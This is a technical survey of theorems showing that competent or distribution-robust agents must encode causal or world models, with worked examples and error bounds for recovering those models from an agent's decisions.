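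Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the original proof shows at most that an optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it, not that the regulator does this internally. The same objection applies to Theorem 1, as the 16-number list shows. The original proof also lets the regulator see the state directly, so there is nothing for it to work out. Wentworth first fixes this second problem by giving the regulator imperfect information and having it maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends only on the probability of each state given what it has seen. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the original theorem to imperfect knowledge and random outcomes.

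Wentworth adds a memory bottleneck to show that a regulator must store a model. Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator can carry only a summary of the first round into the second. For example, a doctor reads a patient's file, writes a short note and gives the file back. Later the doctor learns how harmful each mistake would be and has to decide whether to treat the patient, with only the note as a record of the file. If one file implies a 30% chance of disease and another implies 35%, some set of harms makes treatment right for the second patient and wrong for the first, so the two notes have to differ. If two files both imply 30%, the notes must be identical, since any difference would be information that the doctor never needs. The note therefore records the probability of disease, in some code.

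Wentworth's result requires optimal decisions, information that arrives in stages, a summary with as little information as possible, and enough variety in the second round to separate any two beliefs. With these assumptions, the result constrains what the regulator stores, which Theorem 1 doesn't. But the regulator stores only a belief about the current state, which is less than a causal model.

One could try to combine the two results by treating the first round as training data, with enough of it to determine the causal model, and the second as a description of the shift. The agent's memory must then preserve everything that affects its best policy under some shift, and by Theorem 1 that is almost always the whole causal model. The memory could still be the list, because Wentworth's result limits how much information the memory contains, but not how that information is encoded or how much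 storage it takes up. Someone with the 80 probabilities and the utility function could calculate all trillion entries, so the list contains no more information about the training data than the 80 probabilities do. A limit on storage space or computing time might favour the causal model, but proving that would require a different theorem.

### Why earlier causal theorems don't settle the matter

The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't make Theorem 1 unnecessary, because it doesn't by itself show that an agent without causal knowledge must fail after some intervention. It concerns three levels of questions: what tends to occur together, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. It shows that in almost all environments, the answers at one level don't determine all the answers at the next.

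An agent can lack the answer to a causal question and still make the best decision. The records in the toxin example also fit a network in which the disease causes exposure. After do(X = 0), 30% of patients are ill, while the reversed network predicts 50%. Treatment is worthwhile only if more than 60% are ill, so an agent with either network correctly leaves the patients untreated. After do(X = 1), 80% are ill but the reversed network still predicts 50%, so an agent that relies on it wrongly leaves the patients untreated and has a regret of 0.20.

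How much causal knowledge an agent needs therefore depends on the decisions it faces, which the causal hierarchy theorem does not address. Richens and Everitt call the optimal decisions under all the mixtures "L2-complete", where L2 is the level of interventions. These decisions are only part of L2, but an observer can derive the rest from them for the variables that affect utility.

Transportability theory can't replace Theorem 1 either, because it covers only assumptions about causal structure. Agents can also generalise in other ways. For example, an image classifier designed so that its output doesn't change when an object moves is robust to that shift without any causal diagram. If Richens and Everitt had assumed that agents generalise only through causal assumptions, they would have assumed what they wanted to prove.

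### Predicting the agent's next decision

Theorem 1 is of little help in predicting what an agent will do after a shift. The recovery procedure requires the agent's decisions under every mixture of local interventions, so an observer who completes it has already seen how the agent responds to those shifts. The recovered model is still useful for other goals and for soft interventions, but a safety tester usually has to predict decisions before the shift happens.

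Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer can predict about an agent from its behaviour in the training environment alone. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effect of each decision in that environment. They call such an agent grounded. Many models can satisfy this condition, and the observer doesn't know which one the agent uses.

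Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure level. Among these, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half of the time. A second drug now brings everyone to that level. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at that level, so the overall success rate could be from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The agent's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be between −0.4 and 0.8. They construct two models that agree on all the training data, one with an advantage of 0.6 and the other with −0.4, so a competent agent might choose either treatment.

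The observer could rule out treatment 0 if more of the training patients had the new blood pressure. If the share were p and the success rates among those patients stayed the same, treatment 1 would work for at least p of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 1 − p/2, so the agent is certain to prefer treatment 1 once p exceeds two thirds. Behaviour in several training environments also narrows the range.

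Weaker assumptions widen the range, as Bellot and colleagues show for the same example:

| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Highest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the agent is grounded | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| As above, but the agent's model may be off by 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Grounded, but the agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases where the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | 0.82 |
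| The share of patients with that blood pressure rises to 90%, for reasons the agent doesn't know | −0.55 | 1.00 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, and the agent knows nothing more | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row comes from random sampling, and the limits in the fourth are not the tightest possible. The last row holds regardless of the training data, so an agent that knows only that something has changed is completely unpredictable to this observer. In the third row, the observer measures one goal and the agent pursues another. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, behaviour in training again puts no limit on what the agent will prefer.

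The agent's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues compare the outcome an agent expects for a person with the outcome it would expect if that person had belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour in training is compatible both with an agent that believes there is no difference and with one that believes the difference is large.

Harm raises a similar difficulty for the recovered causal model. Richens and Everitt suggest that such models could support formal definitions of harm, some of which ask whether a patient would have been better off with another treatment. Suppose two treatments each work for half of all patients. If they work for the same half, neither does harm compared with the other, but if they work for opposite halves, choosing either one harms 50% of patients. The causal Bayesian network recovered in Theorem 1 gives each treatment's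 success rate but not whether the same patients benefit from both, which is a question at the third level of the hierarchy. Bellot and colleagues also give bounds on harm, but the printed formula puts harm at its maximum when both treatments always work, so it must contain an error.

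## Agents whose actions change their environment

The theorems of Richens and Everitt cover tasks like diagnosis, in which the decision affects utility directly and in no other way. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* calls this restriction "pretty major", and it excludes most of what people want agents to do. For example, a self-driving car changes lane occupancy, traffic flow and the behaviour of other drivers as it crosses a city (*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, 2025). One later theorem covers such agents if they cope with every shift in their environment. Another covers agents that can achieve many different goals in a fixed environment.

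### Why mediation breaks the earlier proof

In the toxin example, the agent's decision to treat a patient had no effect on whether the patient was ill. The probabilities were therefore the same under both decisions, and the observer could solve for the one unknown probability in the expected utility gap. In a mediated task, each decision leads to its own distribution, so a single gap contains at least two unknowns.

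Take the sprinkler agent, with invented numbers. Wet grass is worth 1 and running the sprinkler costs 0.4. On a dry day, the grass gets wet with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler runs and 0.1 if it doesn't. The expected utility gap between running the sprinkler and leaving it off is

$$(0.9-0.1)-0.4=0.4$$

If the two probabilities were 1.0 and 0.2, the gap would still be 0.4. The observer can't tell these cases apart by intervening on the grass either. Setting it to wet or dry removes the sprinkler's effect, and swapping wet and dry reverses it. In any mixture of these interventions, the gap depends on the two probabilities only through their difference, which is 0.8 in both cases. An optimal agent therefore makes the same decisions in both environments after every mixture of local interventions. If the agent had a different utility function, the observer could learn a different combination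 of the two probabilities from its decisions, but still only one.

### What the observer has to know in advance

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even in mediated tasks, where the agent's actions change that environment. Their May 2025 workshop paper sets out the procedure under nine assumptions. As in the unmediated case, the observer knows the variables and the utility function, and the agent is optimal after every mixture of local interventions. The model must also include every common cause, and no two influences may cancel exactly.

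The most important new assumption is that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects (its children), what else causes them, and how probable each of their values is given all their causes. For the sprinkler, this means knowing how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass.

With that knowledge, the observer can find the other probabilities much as before. Suppose that rain always wets the grass, so the gap on a rainy day is −0.4, and that it rains on 20% of days in July. The gap for July is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the agent runs the sprinkler. The observer applies do(month = July) with probability q and do(month = July, rain = yes) with probability 1 − q. The agent switches when

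$$0.24q-0.4(1-q)=0$$

which is at q = 0.625. From this the observer calculates the gap of 0.24, and then the 20% chance of rain.

The observer can also turn part of a mediated task into an unmediated one. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example of an agent that must match a hidden variable, A, the decision also affects a variable B, which may affect A. Fixing B stops the decision from influencing A. The observer calculated the earlier probability of 0.7 for A = 0 with B fixed at 0. With B fixed at 1, the agent switches at 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so B causes A.

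For a single decision, the claim that a robust agent must have learned the causal model needs an exception for the direct effects of the agent's own action. The sprinkler agent can act optimally knowing only that the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass by 0.8 on a dry day. An observer can't recover the separate probabilities of wet grass with the sprinkler on and off from the agent's decisions, because the agent doesn't need them to choose.

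The assumption that replaces domain dependence is that no single decision is best for every setting of the environment variables that directly determine utility. This is equivalent to domain dependence in unmediated tasks but stricter in mediated ones. The sprinkler task fails it if the sprinkler costs the same to run whether the grass is wet or dry, because leaving the sprinkler off is then always better once the state of the grass is fixed. Yet the best policy still changes with the chance of rain, and the observer could recover that chance in July. In a rainy month, when the agent leaves the sprinkler off, the observer would need an intervention that makes running it better. Fixing the state of the grass can't do this, but do(rain = no) can. The assumption is therefore sufficient for the proof but not necessary in every task.

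The worst-case running time includes a term that grows as n³b²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any of them can take. For 20 yes/no variables, that term is about nine quadrillion. The workshop version also covers only optimal agents, although Ceriscioli and Mohan write that they are extending it to agents with some regret. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) lists the agent's level of performance among the conditions that determine how much of the model an observer can identify.

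### Several agents and several decisions

One robust agent can be enough to reveal the causal model of an environment that it shares with others. Ceriscioli and Mohan give an example of two agents that pursue the same utility, where the first sees nothing before it decides and the second sees a variable Z. An outside observer needs to query only the first agent. The second agent's decision becomes an ordinary variable, and that agent's policy sets its probabilities. The observer can choose this policy, if it knows what the second agent sees, or leave the policy fixed and learn it along with the rest of the model. In both cases the policy must respond to everything the second agent sees. Once the observer has the full model, it can calculate the best policy for either agent under any shift.

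This procedure works only if the second agent keeps the same policy while the observer changes the environment, which a person or another adaptive agent might not do. The procedure also ignores variables that do not affect the robust agent's utility, so the observer may miss something that matters only to the second agent.

Ceriscioli and Mohan treat sequential tasks in a similar way. They take two consecutive time steps of a POMDP, turn the earlier decision into an ordinary variable, and drop the earlier reward, which leaves only the later decision. Even if the agent sees only some of the state variables, the observer can recover the hidden ones if they affect the reward or the agent's observations. If the transition probabilities stay constant over time, two steps are enough to find the causal links within a step and from one step to the next.

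This construction also removes part of the problem with direct effects. The observer still has to know what a decision affects within its own time step, but not what it affects in the next one. For example, the observer could set yesterday's sprinkler to on and then to off, and compare the points at which the agent switches its decision today. One point gives the chance of wet soil after watering and the other gives the chance without watering, because yesterday's action is now part of the environment of today's decision.

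However, the construction keeps only one reward, and the agent's decision must be optimal for that reward alone. Most sequential agents maximise long-run total reward and will accept less now to get more later. An observer who assumed they maximised only the immediate reward would misinterpret their decisions, except at the last step of a task, when no later rewards remain.

The procedure needs more work when the environment changes with time. On a farm, for example, irrigation barely affects soil moisture in the rainy season because the soil is already saturated. An observer who studied two rainy days would conclude that irrigation has no effect on moisture, which is false in the dry season. Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest two solutions. One is to make time part of the state, which requires the agent to be optimal under interventions on the date. The other is to repeat the procedure for each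 pair of time steps, which requires the agent to be optimal at every pair.

Their examples show how the procedure works when it is given a perfect policy for every shift, but the workshop paper reports no test on trained agents. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* adapts the same construction for planning, so a causal model recovered from one agent could in principle help another plan for new shifts.

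### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to achieve many goals in an environment whose mechanisms never change. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a choice between alternative sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

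In this theorem, δ is a proportion rather than an amount of utility. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the policy of such an agent determines an approximate world model. An observer can estimate the probability that an action leads from one state to another by giving the agent an either-or goal that works like a bet.

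Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. If the robot's first action is a, it succeeds only if the door opens at most k times, and if its first action is b, only if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the action that matches the more likely outcome.

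The observer raises k from zero in steps of one. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so at k = 2 an optimal robot bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so at k = 3 it bets on at most three. The value of k at which the robot switches is the median number of openings, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. The robot would have switched at the same point for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so a finer estimate takes more attempts. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (push the door, then get one of the two outcomes), and the first action adds one, so a goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1.

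An imperfect robot may choose the less likely side if that side's chance of winning is at least 1 − δ times the other side's. With δ = 0.5, the switch for the sticky door can come at 2, 3 or 4.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Write X for the number of successes in N attempts and k* for the value at which the agent switches. The bets on either side of the switch imply that

$$P(X\ge k^*)\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

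and that P(X ≤ k*) is at least as large as the same fraction. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality limits the chance of a result t or more standard deviations above the average to 1/(1 + t²), and likewise for results below it. Combining the two shows that k* lies within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the average. Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's bound on the error in a transition probability P:

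$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and n = 51 (25 attempts), the bound is 0.10 if δ = 0 and 0.14 if δ = 0.5. The table gives the bound for deeper goals and a much less reliable agent.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 501 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.10 |

The bound is loose. With 25 attempts and P = 0.5, an optimal agent switches at 12 or 13, so the estimate is off by only 0.02. An agent with δ = 0.5 can switch anywhere from 11 to 14, so its error is at most 0.06. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks as δ/√n plus a term of order 1/n.

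They stress that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. This is true, but the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose an agent has an independent chance of failing at each sub-goal, compared with the best possible agent. To keep 1% of the best agent's success rate over 5,001 sub-goals, it would have to fail at fewer than one in a thousand of them.

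The either-or goals are also unusual tasks. Telling whether a door will open more than 12 times in 25 attempts is nearly the same as estimating the probability that it opens, so the agent's answers unsurprisingly reveal an estimate. The proof requires competence only at a small set of such goals. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets would work, and their simplified algorithm uses a different one, but the theorem doesn't show that competence at everyday tasks, such as delivering parcels, is enough.

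The observer needs less for this procedure than for the one based on shifts. The observer needs only the agent's policy and the lists of states and actions, doesn't have to change the environment, and already knows the agent's goal because the observer set it.

The same procedure can recover an agent's beliefs even when they are wrong. Suppose the robot thinks the door opens 70% of the time. It then switches at k = 7 instead of 3, and the observer's estimate is 0.7. Richens and colleagues show that if one assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own world model, the theorem recovers that model with the same error bound. The observer can't determine from the switch alone whether 0.7 is the door's true probability of opening or the robot's mistaken belief about it. To conclude that it is the true probability, the observer needs independent evidence that the robot succeeds at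 its goals.

### Rare transitions and immediate goals

The error bound is smaller for rare transitions, but it can still be large compared with the transition's probability. If P = 0.001 and n = 51, the bound is 0.006, which is six times P. Such a transition has a 97.5% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so an optimal agent immediately bets on "at most zero" and the observer estimates the probability as zero. The goal needs at least 693 attempts, which requires a depth of 1,387, for the bets to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from an impossible event.

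Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited skill or goal depth may not have to learn every rare transition. This matters because they propose using the theorem to extract a world model from a capable agent and then using that model to check whether plans are safe. Accidents are often rare, so the extracted model could give an accident a probability of zero even if the agent performs well at all the goals within its depth.

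An agent that optimizes only for the next step reveals even less. Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if an agent is optimal for every goal that must be achieved immediately after its first action, its policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities. For example, an agent that must open a door at once needs to know only that pushing works more often than kicking. It pushes whether the two actions work 90% and 60% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. An observer cannot even be sure that pushing works more often, because either choice would be optimal if the two actions were equally good.

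A myopic agent still needs to know something about its environment, since it has to pick a best action for every set of target states. Theorem 2 shows only that this knowledge need not include probabilities.

The toxin agent also made one decision at a time, but its decisions revealed probabilities because the observer could adjust a mixture of interventions until the agent changed its decision. In a fixed environment, the observer has no such mixtures. The either-or goals instead use a count of successes over many attempts, which is impossible when a goal ends after one step.

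### A trained agent that fails some goals

Richens and colleagues tested the approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to only some of the states. They trained agents on records of what happened under a random policy. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. The researchers then used a simplified version of their algorithm to recover a world model from each agent, and compared it with the true transition probabilities. They repeated the experiment ten times with new training records of the same length.

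For each agent, they found the greatest goal depth at which its average regret was at most 0.04. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem's bound. The error was also lower for agents with lower average regret on goals of depth 50.

The agents did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Regardless of the length of the training record or the goal depth, every agent failed completely at some achievable goals, so its worst-case δ was 1, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The recovered transition probabilities still had a low average error, so in this environment complete failure at some goals did not prevent accurate recovery as long as the agent did well on average. However, individual transitions can have large errors even when the average error is low, and an environment with 20 fully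 visible states is far simpler than most in which people would want to use the method.

### Generalising over goals and over shifts

The world model in this theorem gives the effects of the agent's actions, but not how different parts of the state affect one another within a time step. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

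Suppose a controller checks once a minute whether a machine's motor is overheating and whether an alarm is on. While the machine runs, the motor overheats with the alarm on in 27% of minutes, the motor overheats without an alarm in 3%, and neither happens in 70%. If the controller knows these figures and those for its other actions, it has all it needs to plan for any goal. But the figures fit a model in which overheating causes the alarm and a model in which the alarm causes overheating equally well.

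If somebody disconnects the alarm, the motor will still overheat in 30% of minutes. An agent with the reversed model would base its prediction on only the minutes without an alarm and expect overheating in 3 out of 73, or about 4%. If an inspection costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of 1 whenever the motor is overheating, the agent will stop inspecting, and its regret will be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 per minute. Its world model was accurate for every action it could take before the shift, so no goal in the original environment would have revealed the mistake.

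How much causal knowledge is missing depends on the length of the time step. If the controller checked the machine every second, it might see the motor overheat in one second and the alarm start in the next. The transition probabilities would include the link from overheating to the alarm, and the order of events would show its direction. If no variable affected another within the same second, the transition probability would be a product of separate factors, one for each variable, given the previous state and action. When the agent sees the whole state, those factors are a causal model of the environment, and they still predict correctly after somebody disconnects the alarm.

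## Average performance, partial observation and specialised agents

Most real agents, like those Richens and colleagues trained, don't meet the conditions of the worst-case goal-depth theorem. They do well on average but not always, choose partly at random, see only part of their environment, and are much better at some tasks than at others. Several papers from 2026 work out what low regret still implies for such agents.

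### Average regret

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from a single bet. The sticky door, which opens 30% of the time, has a 65% chance of opening at most three times in ten pushes. A robot that picks the wrong side 10% of the time wins 62% of its bets instead of 65%, so its regret, as a proportion of the best possible success rate, is 0.046. In general, if the better side wins with probability 1/2 + m and the agent picks the other side with probability w, then

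$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

The fraction is the normalised margin, which is the difference between the two sides' chances divided by the larger chance. For the door it is 0.46. An agent with low regret can make few wrong choices if the margin is large, but it can choose wrongly every time if the two sides are almost equally likely.

As before, the observer asks the robot to bet on "at most k" or "more than k" openings in N pushes, for every k from 0 to N. The observer then adds up the probabilities with which the robot chooses "more than k", subtracts a half and divides by N, instead of looking for a single switch. For an optimal robot, the sum is the value of k at which it switches.

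Nayebi bounds the error by splitting the bets at a chosen margin γ (not a discount factor here). Regret says little about bets with a smaller margin, so the proof allows the robot to get all of them wrong. But these bets all have a k within t standard deviations of the average number of openings, so there are at most about t√N of them. On the other bets, the chance of a wrong choice is at most the regret divided by c. If δ̄ is the average regret over all transitions and all values of k, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities satisfies

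$$\text{average }|\hat P-P|\le\frac{t}{\sqrt N}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right),\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\quad c=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. With 100 attempts and an average regret of 0.05, the first two terms are 0.173 and 0.075, which sum to about 0.25. The small terms in the proof add roughly 0.04. Since γ appears only in the analysis, one can choose the value that gives the lowest bound, but γ = 0.2 only reduces the sum of the first two terms from 0.25 to 0.24.

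More attempts shrink only the first term. Because c is always below 1, the bound never falls below δ̄. This floor reflects the fact that an agent could know nothing about 5% of the transitions and everything about the rest, and its average regret would still be at most 0.05, however many attempts the goals involved. The worst-case theorem has no such floor because its assumptions rule out an agent that is ignorant of any transition.

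The bound is also weak in environments with many states. The probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state add up to 1, so with 20 states they average 0.05. An observer who ignored the agent and guessed zero for every transition probability would have an average error of 0.05, far below 0.25. The theorem can guarantee a smaller error than this guess only if the average regret is less than one divided by the number of states.

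### Agents that randomise

Nayebi's theorem covers agents that choose at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes also allows random choices but still requires the agent to do well at every goal up to a given depth. The theorem for deterministic agents allows any δ below 1, but Cifuentes' proof needs δ to be below 1/2. A robot that tosses a fair coin for each bet wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best robot, so it meets the requirement at δ = 1/2 without knowing anything about the door. When δ is below 1/2, the error still shrinks as 1/√N. For a transition with probability 0.5, 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the error bound is 0.087, compared with 0.056 for a deterministic agent.

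Cifuentes also reduces the number of alternatives that each goal contains. Ten pushes have 1,024 possible sequences of results, and a bet on "at most three" or "more than three" covers all of them. For deterministic agents, goals with two alternatives are enough. The robot could choose, for example, between making the door open several times in a row and having it stay shut ten times in a row. The door has a 2.8% chance of staying shut ten times in a row, a 9% chance of opening twice in a row and a 2.7% chance of opening three times in a row. An optimal robot therefore chooses two openings over ten failures, but chooses ten failures over three openings. From these two choices, the observer can work out that the door opens between 24.5% and 30.2% of the time.

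The error now shrinks as log N/N, which is faster than 1/√N, but the events soon become extremely unlikely. With 100 failures in a row instead of ten, each option near the switch has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. Such events are too rare in practice for an agent to learn from rewards which option is more likely, or for a tester to check its choice by counting successes.

### When the agent can't see the state

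Recovery by betting works because the chance of winning depends on a single transition probability. If the agent can't see the state, different environments can look the same to it. Suppose a lock contains a hidden dial with ten positions. The dial jumps to a random position before each push, and the lock opens at three of the ten. Another lock has no dial and opens with probability 0.3. An agent can do equally well with a model of either lock, so we can't infer how the dial moves from the agent's success at goals about what it sees.

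Cifuentes nevertheless proves that an observer can recover the transition probabilities of hidden states, provided that the goals refer to those states. A goal could be a bet on how often the dial jumps from position 2 to position 7. Since there is no time limit, it is optimal to place the right bet and then act at random, which eventually produces enough attempts. The agent must know the probability to bet correctly, but it doesn't have to observe anything and may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that it might fail if slow success counted for less. It is an open problem which transitions an observer can recover when goals refer only to observations.

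Nayebi asks what low regret implies about an agent's predictions of its own observations. A test is a sequence of actions and a yes/no question about what the agent will observe if those actions are taken. The agent's history of observations and actions determines the probability of "yes" for each test. An agent with low average regret must bet correctly on most tests where one answer is clearly more likely, but these bets don't reveal the probabilities themselves. For example, suppose a box will show either a red light forever or a blue one forever, whatever anyone does. An optimal agent bets the same way on every test whether the probability of red is 0.6 or 0.9.

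The observer can find the probability by offering the agent a choice between a bet on red and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. The mixtures of interventions in the toxin example work the same way. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

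In these tests, the agent only announces a bet and does not choose the actions that follow. The tests measure skill at prediction, so it is unsurprising that an agent that does well on them can predict. They do not establish whether an agent needs the same predictions to deliver parcels.

Nayebi's theorem about memory is more informative. Two histories can end with the same observation but call for opposite decisions. Suppose the medical assistant sees a patient who takes painkillers. If some earlier patients didn't take any, the chance of disease is 77%. If there were many earlier patients and all of them took painkillers, everyone has probably been prescribed them, and the chance is about 30%. An assistant whose memory doesn't distinguish these histories has to treat them alike. If they are equally common, its regret, as a proportion of the best possible success rate, averages at least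 0.29.

The proof generalises this example. If the right bets in two histories are opposite and the agent can't tell the histories apart, its probabilities of betting wrongly in each history add up to 1. When both margins are at least γ, the average regret for the pair is at least c/2, or one third for γ = 0.25. The total regret depends on how often such conflicts occur, so an agent may safely forget differences that are rarely tested.

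An agent needs this kind of memory when nobody tells it about a distribution shift, because it has to retain evidence about which environment it is in whenever the best decision depends on this. Nayebi compares variables that retain such evidence to emotions, because they could persist and influence many decisions, but the theorem requires only that the memory differ between the two environments. A complete log of past observations would meet this requirement as well as a summary would, just as a lookup table could satisfy the theorems about shifts.

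### Interventions but not counterfactuals

When the agent sees the full state, the recovered probabilities describe what happens if it takes a given action. They are knowledge about interventions as long as no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and its result. Nayebi's bound includes an extra term for any mismatch that such a factor causes. The probabilities cover only interventions on the agent's own action, as in the example of the motor and the alarm.

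Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi gives two models in which a hidden fair coin determines the next state. In the first, heads leads to state 1 and tails to state 0, whatever the agent does. In the second, action 0 has the same effect, but action 1 reverses the outcomes. Each action leads to state 1 half of the time in both models. Suppose the agent took action 0 and reached state 1, so the coin must have landed heads. Action 1 would also have led to state 1 in the first model, but to state 0 in the second.

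The agent takes only one action per toss, so its chance of achieving any goal is the same in both models. The agent can therefore have zero regret and still be wrong about every counterfactual of this kind. The same problem made it impossible to tell whether two treatments help the same patients or different ones. It does not arise in a deterministic environment, because there is no hidden coin and the transition probabilities determine what each action would have done.

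### Certifying one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that guarantees covering all goals are unrealistic because small failures multiply. If a robot succeeds at a task 99% as often as the best robot, it will succeed less than 10% as often at a goal that requires repeating the task 230 times. They prove that any suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on the current state and the goal exceeds every failure rate δ below 1 once the goals are deep enough.

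The result doesn't cover every imperfect agent. For example, an agent with memory could make one small mistake on its first move and act optimally from then on, which would keep its δ low at any depth. But most real agents can repeat their mistakes, so a guarantee that holds at depth 10 may be useless at depth 1,000.

Lu and colleagues therefore check what an agent knows about one transition at a time. For the sticky door, the robot chooses between making it open exactly r times in N pushes and making it open exactly r + 1 times. An optimal robot changes its choice at a value of r that locates the door's probability of opening within an interval of width 1/(N + 1). If the robot's failure rate on these particular goals is at most δ, and δ is below 1/2, the error is at most

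$$|\hat P-P|\le\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The first term shrinks as 1/N, and the robot's skill at other goals doesn't affect the bound. For P = 0.5, 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.008, compared with 0.05 from the worst-case theorem.

This improvement comes from a sharper analysis, not from better goals. With δ = 0.1, a robot facing the new goals can switch anywhere from r = 47 to r = 53, because neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so the estimate can be off by 0.03. With the older bets on "at most k" or "more than k", the same robot would have to switch at exactly 50, and the estimate would be correct. Richens and colleagues' own result for small δ also has a regret term that shrinks with depth, while the second term in the new bound stays the same as N grows.

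The certification procedure also requires the true transition probability. If the robot's failure rate is at most δ, each of its choices implies an upper or lower limit on that probability. The procedure certifies the transition only if the true value lies within all these limits. It can therefore test whether an agent knows a transition probability that somebody has already measured, for example in a simulator, but it can't discover an unknown one. Without this check, an observer might mistake a confident error for knowledge, as with the robot that believes the door opens 70% of the time.

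Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on random walks in a world with 20 states. As the goals became deeper, the average error fell for certified estimates but stayed high for uncertified ones. Part of this difference is automatic, because the procedure discards estimates that conflict with the true values. They ran a more practical test in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. This supports using certification to decide where to trust an agent, though only in a maze whose dynamics the researchers knew.

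### Agents with limited skills

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, limit the model to an agent's affordances, which are the actions that reliably have the effect the agent intends in a given state. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block that is within reach and has nothing on top of it. Their theorem implies that if a deterministic agent stays within a regret bound on most tasks of depth n, its policy encodes the effects of the afforded actions. The theorem does not cover other actions.

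Suppose the depth is 100, the regret bound is 0.1 and the agent exceeds it on at most 5% of tasks. The typical scale of the model's error is then 0.055, and the probability that an error exceeds 0.105 is at most 2.8%. This calculation assumes that failing at one task makes the agent no more likely to fail at another, which is a strong assumption because a single false belief can cause many failures. For example, a robot that thinks the sticky door opens 70% of the time gets every bet from k = 3 to k = 6 wrong.

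Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no reward within its budget of four simulations. When the language model first listed the feasible actions, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one. These results, averaged over four runs, show that a shorter list of actions makes planning easier, but they don't test whether a competent agent must have a partial model.

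An agent may be even more specialised and pursue only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much its policy reveals. They assume that the observer starts with no information about the transition probabilities, treating all possible environments as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward that differs between at least two states. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and never randomises. The policy then provides exactly

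$$(\text{number of states})\times\log_2(\text{number of actions})$$

bits of information about the environment.

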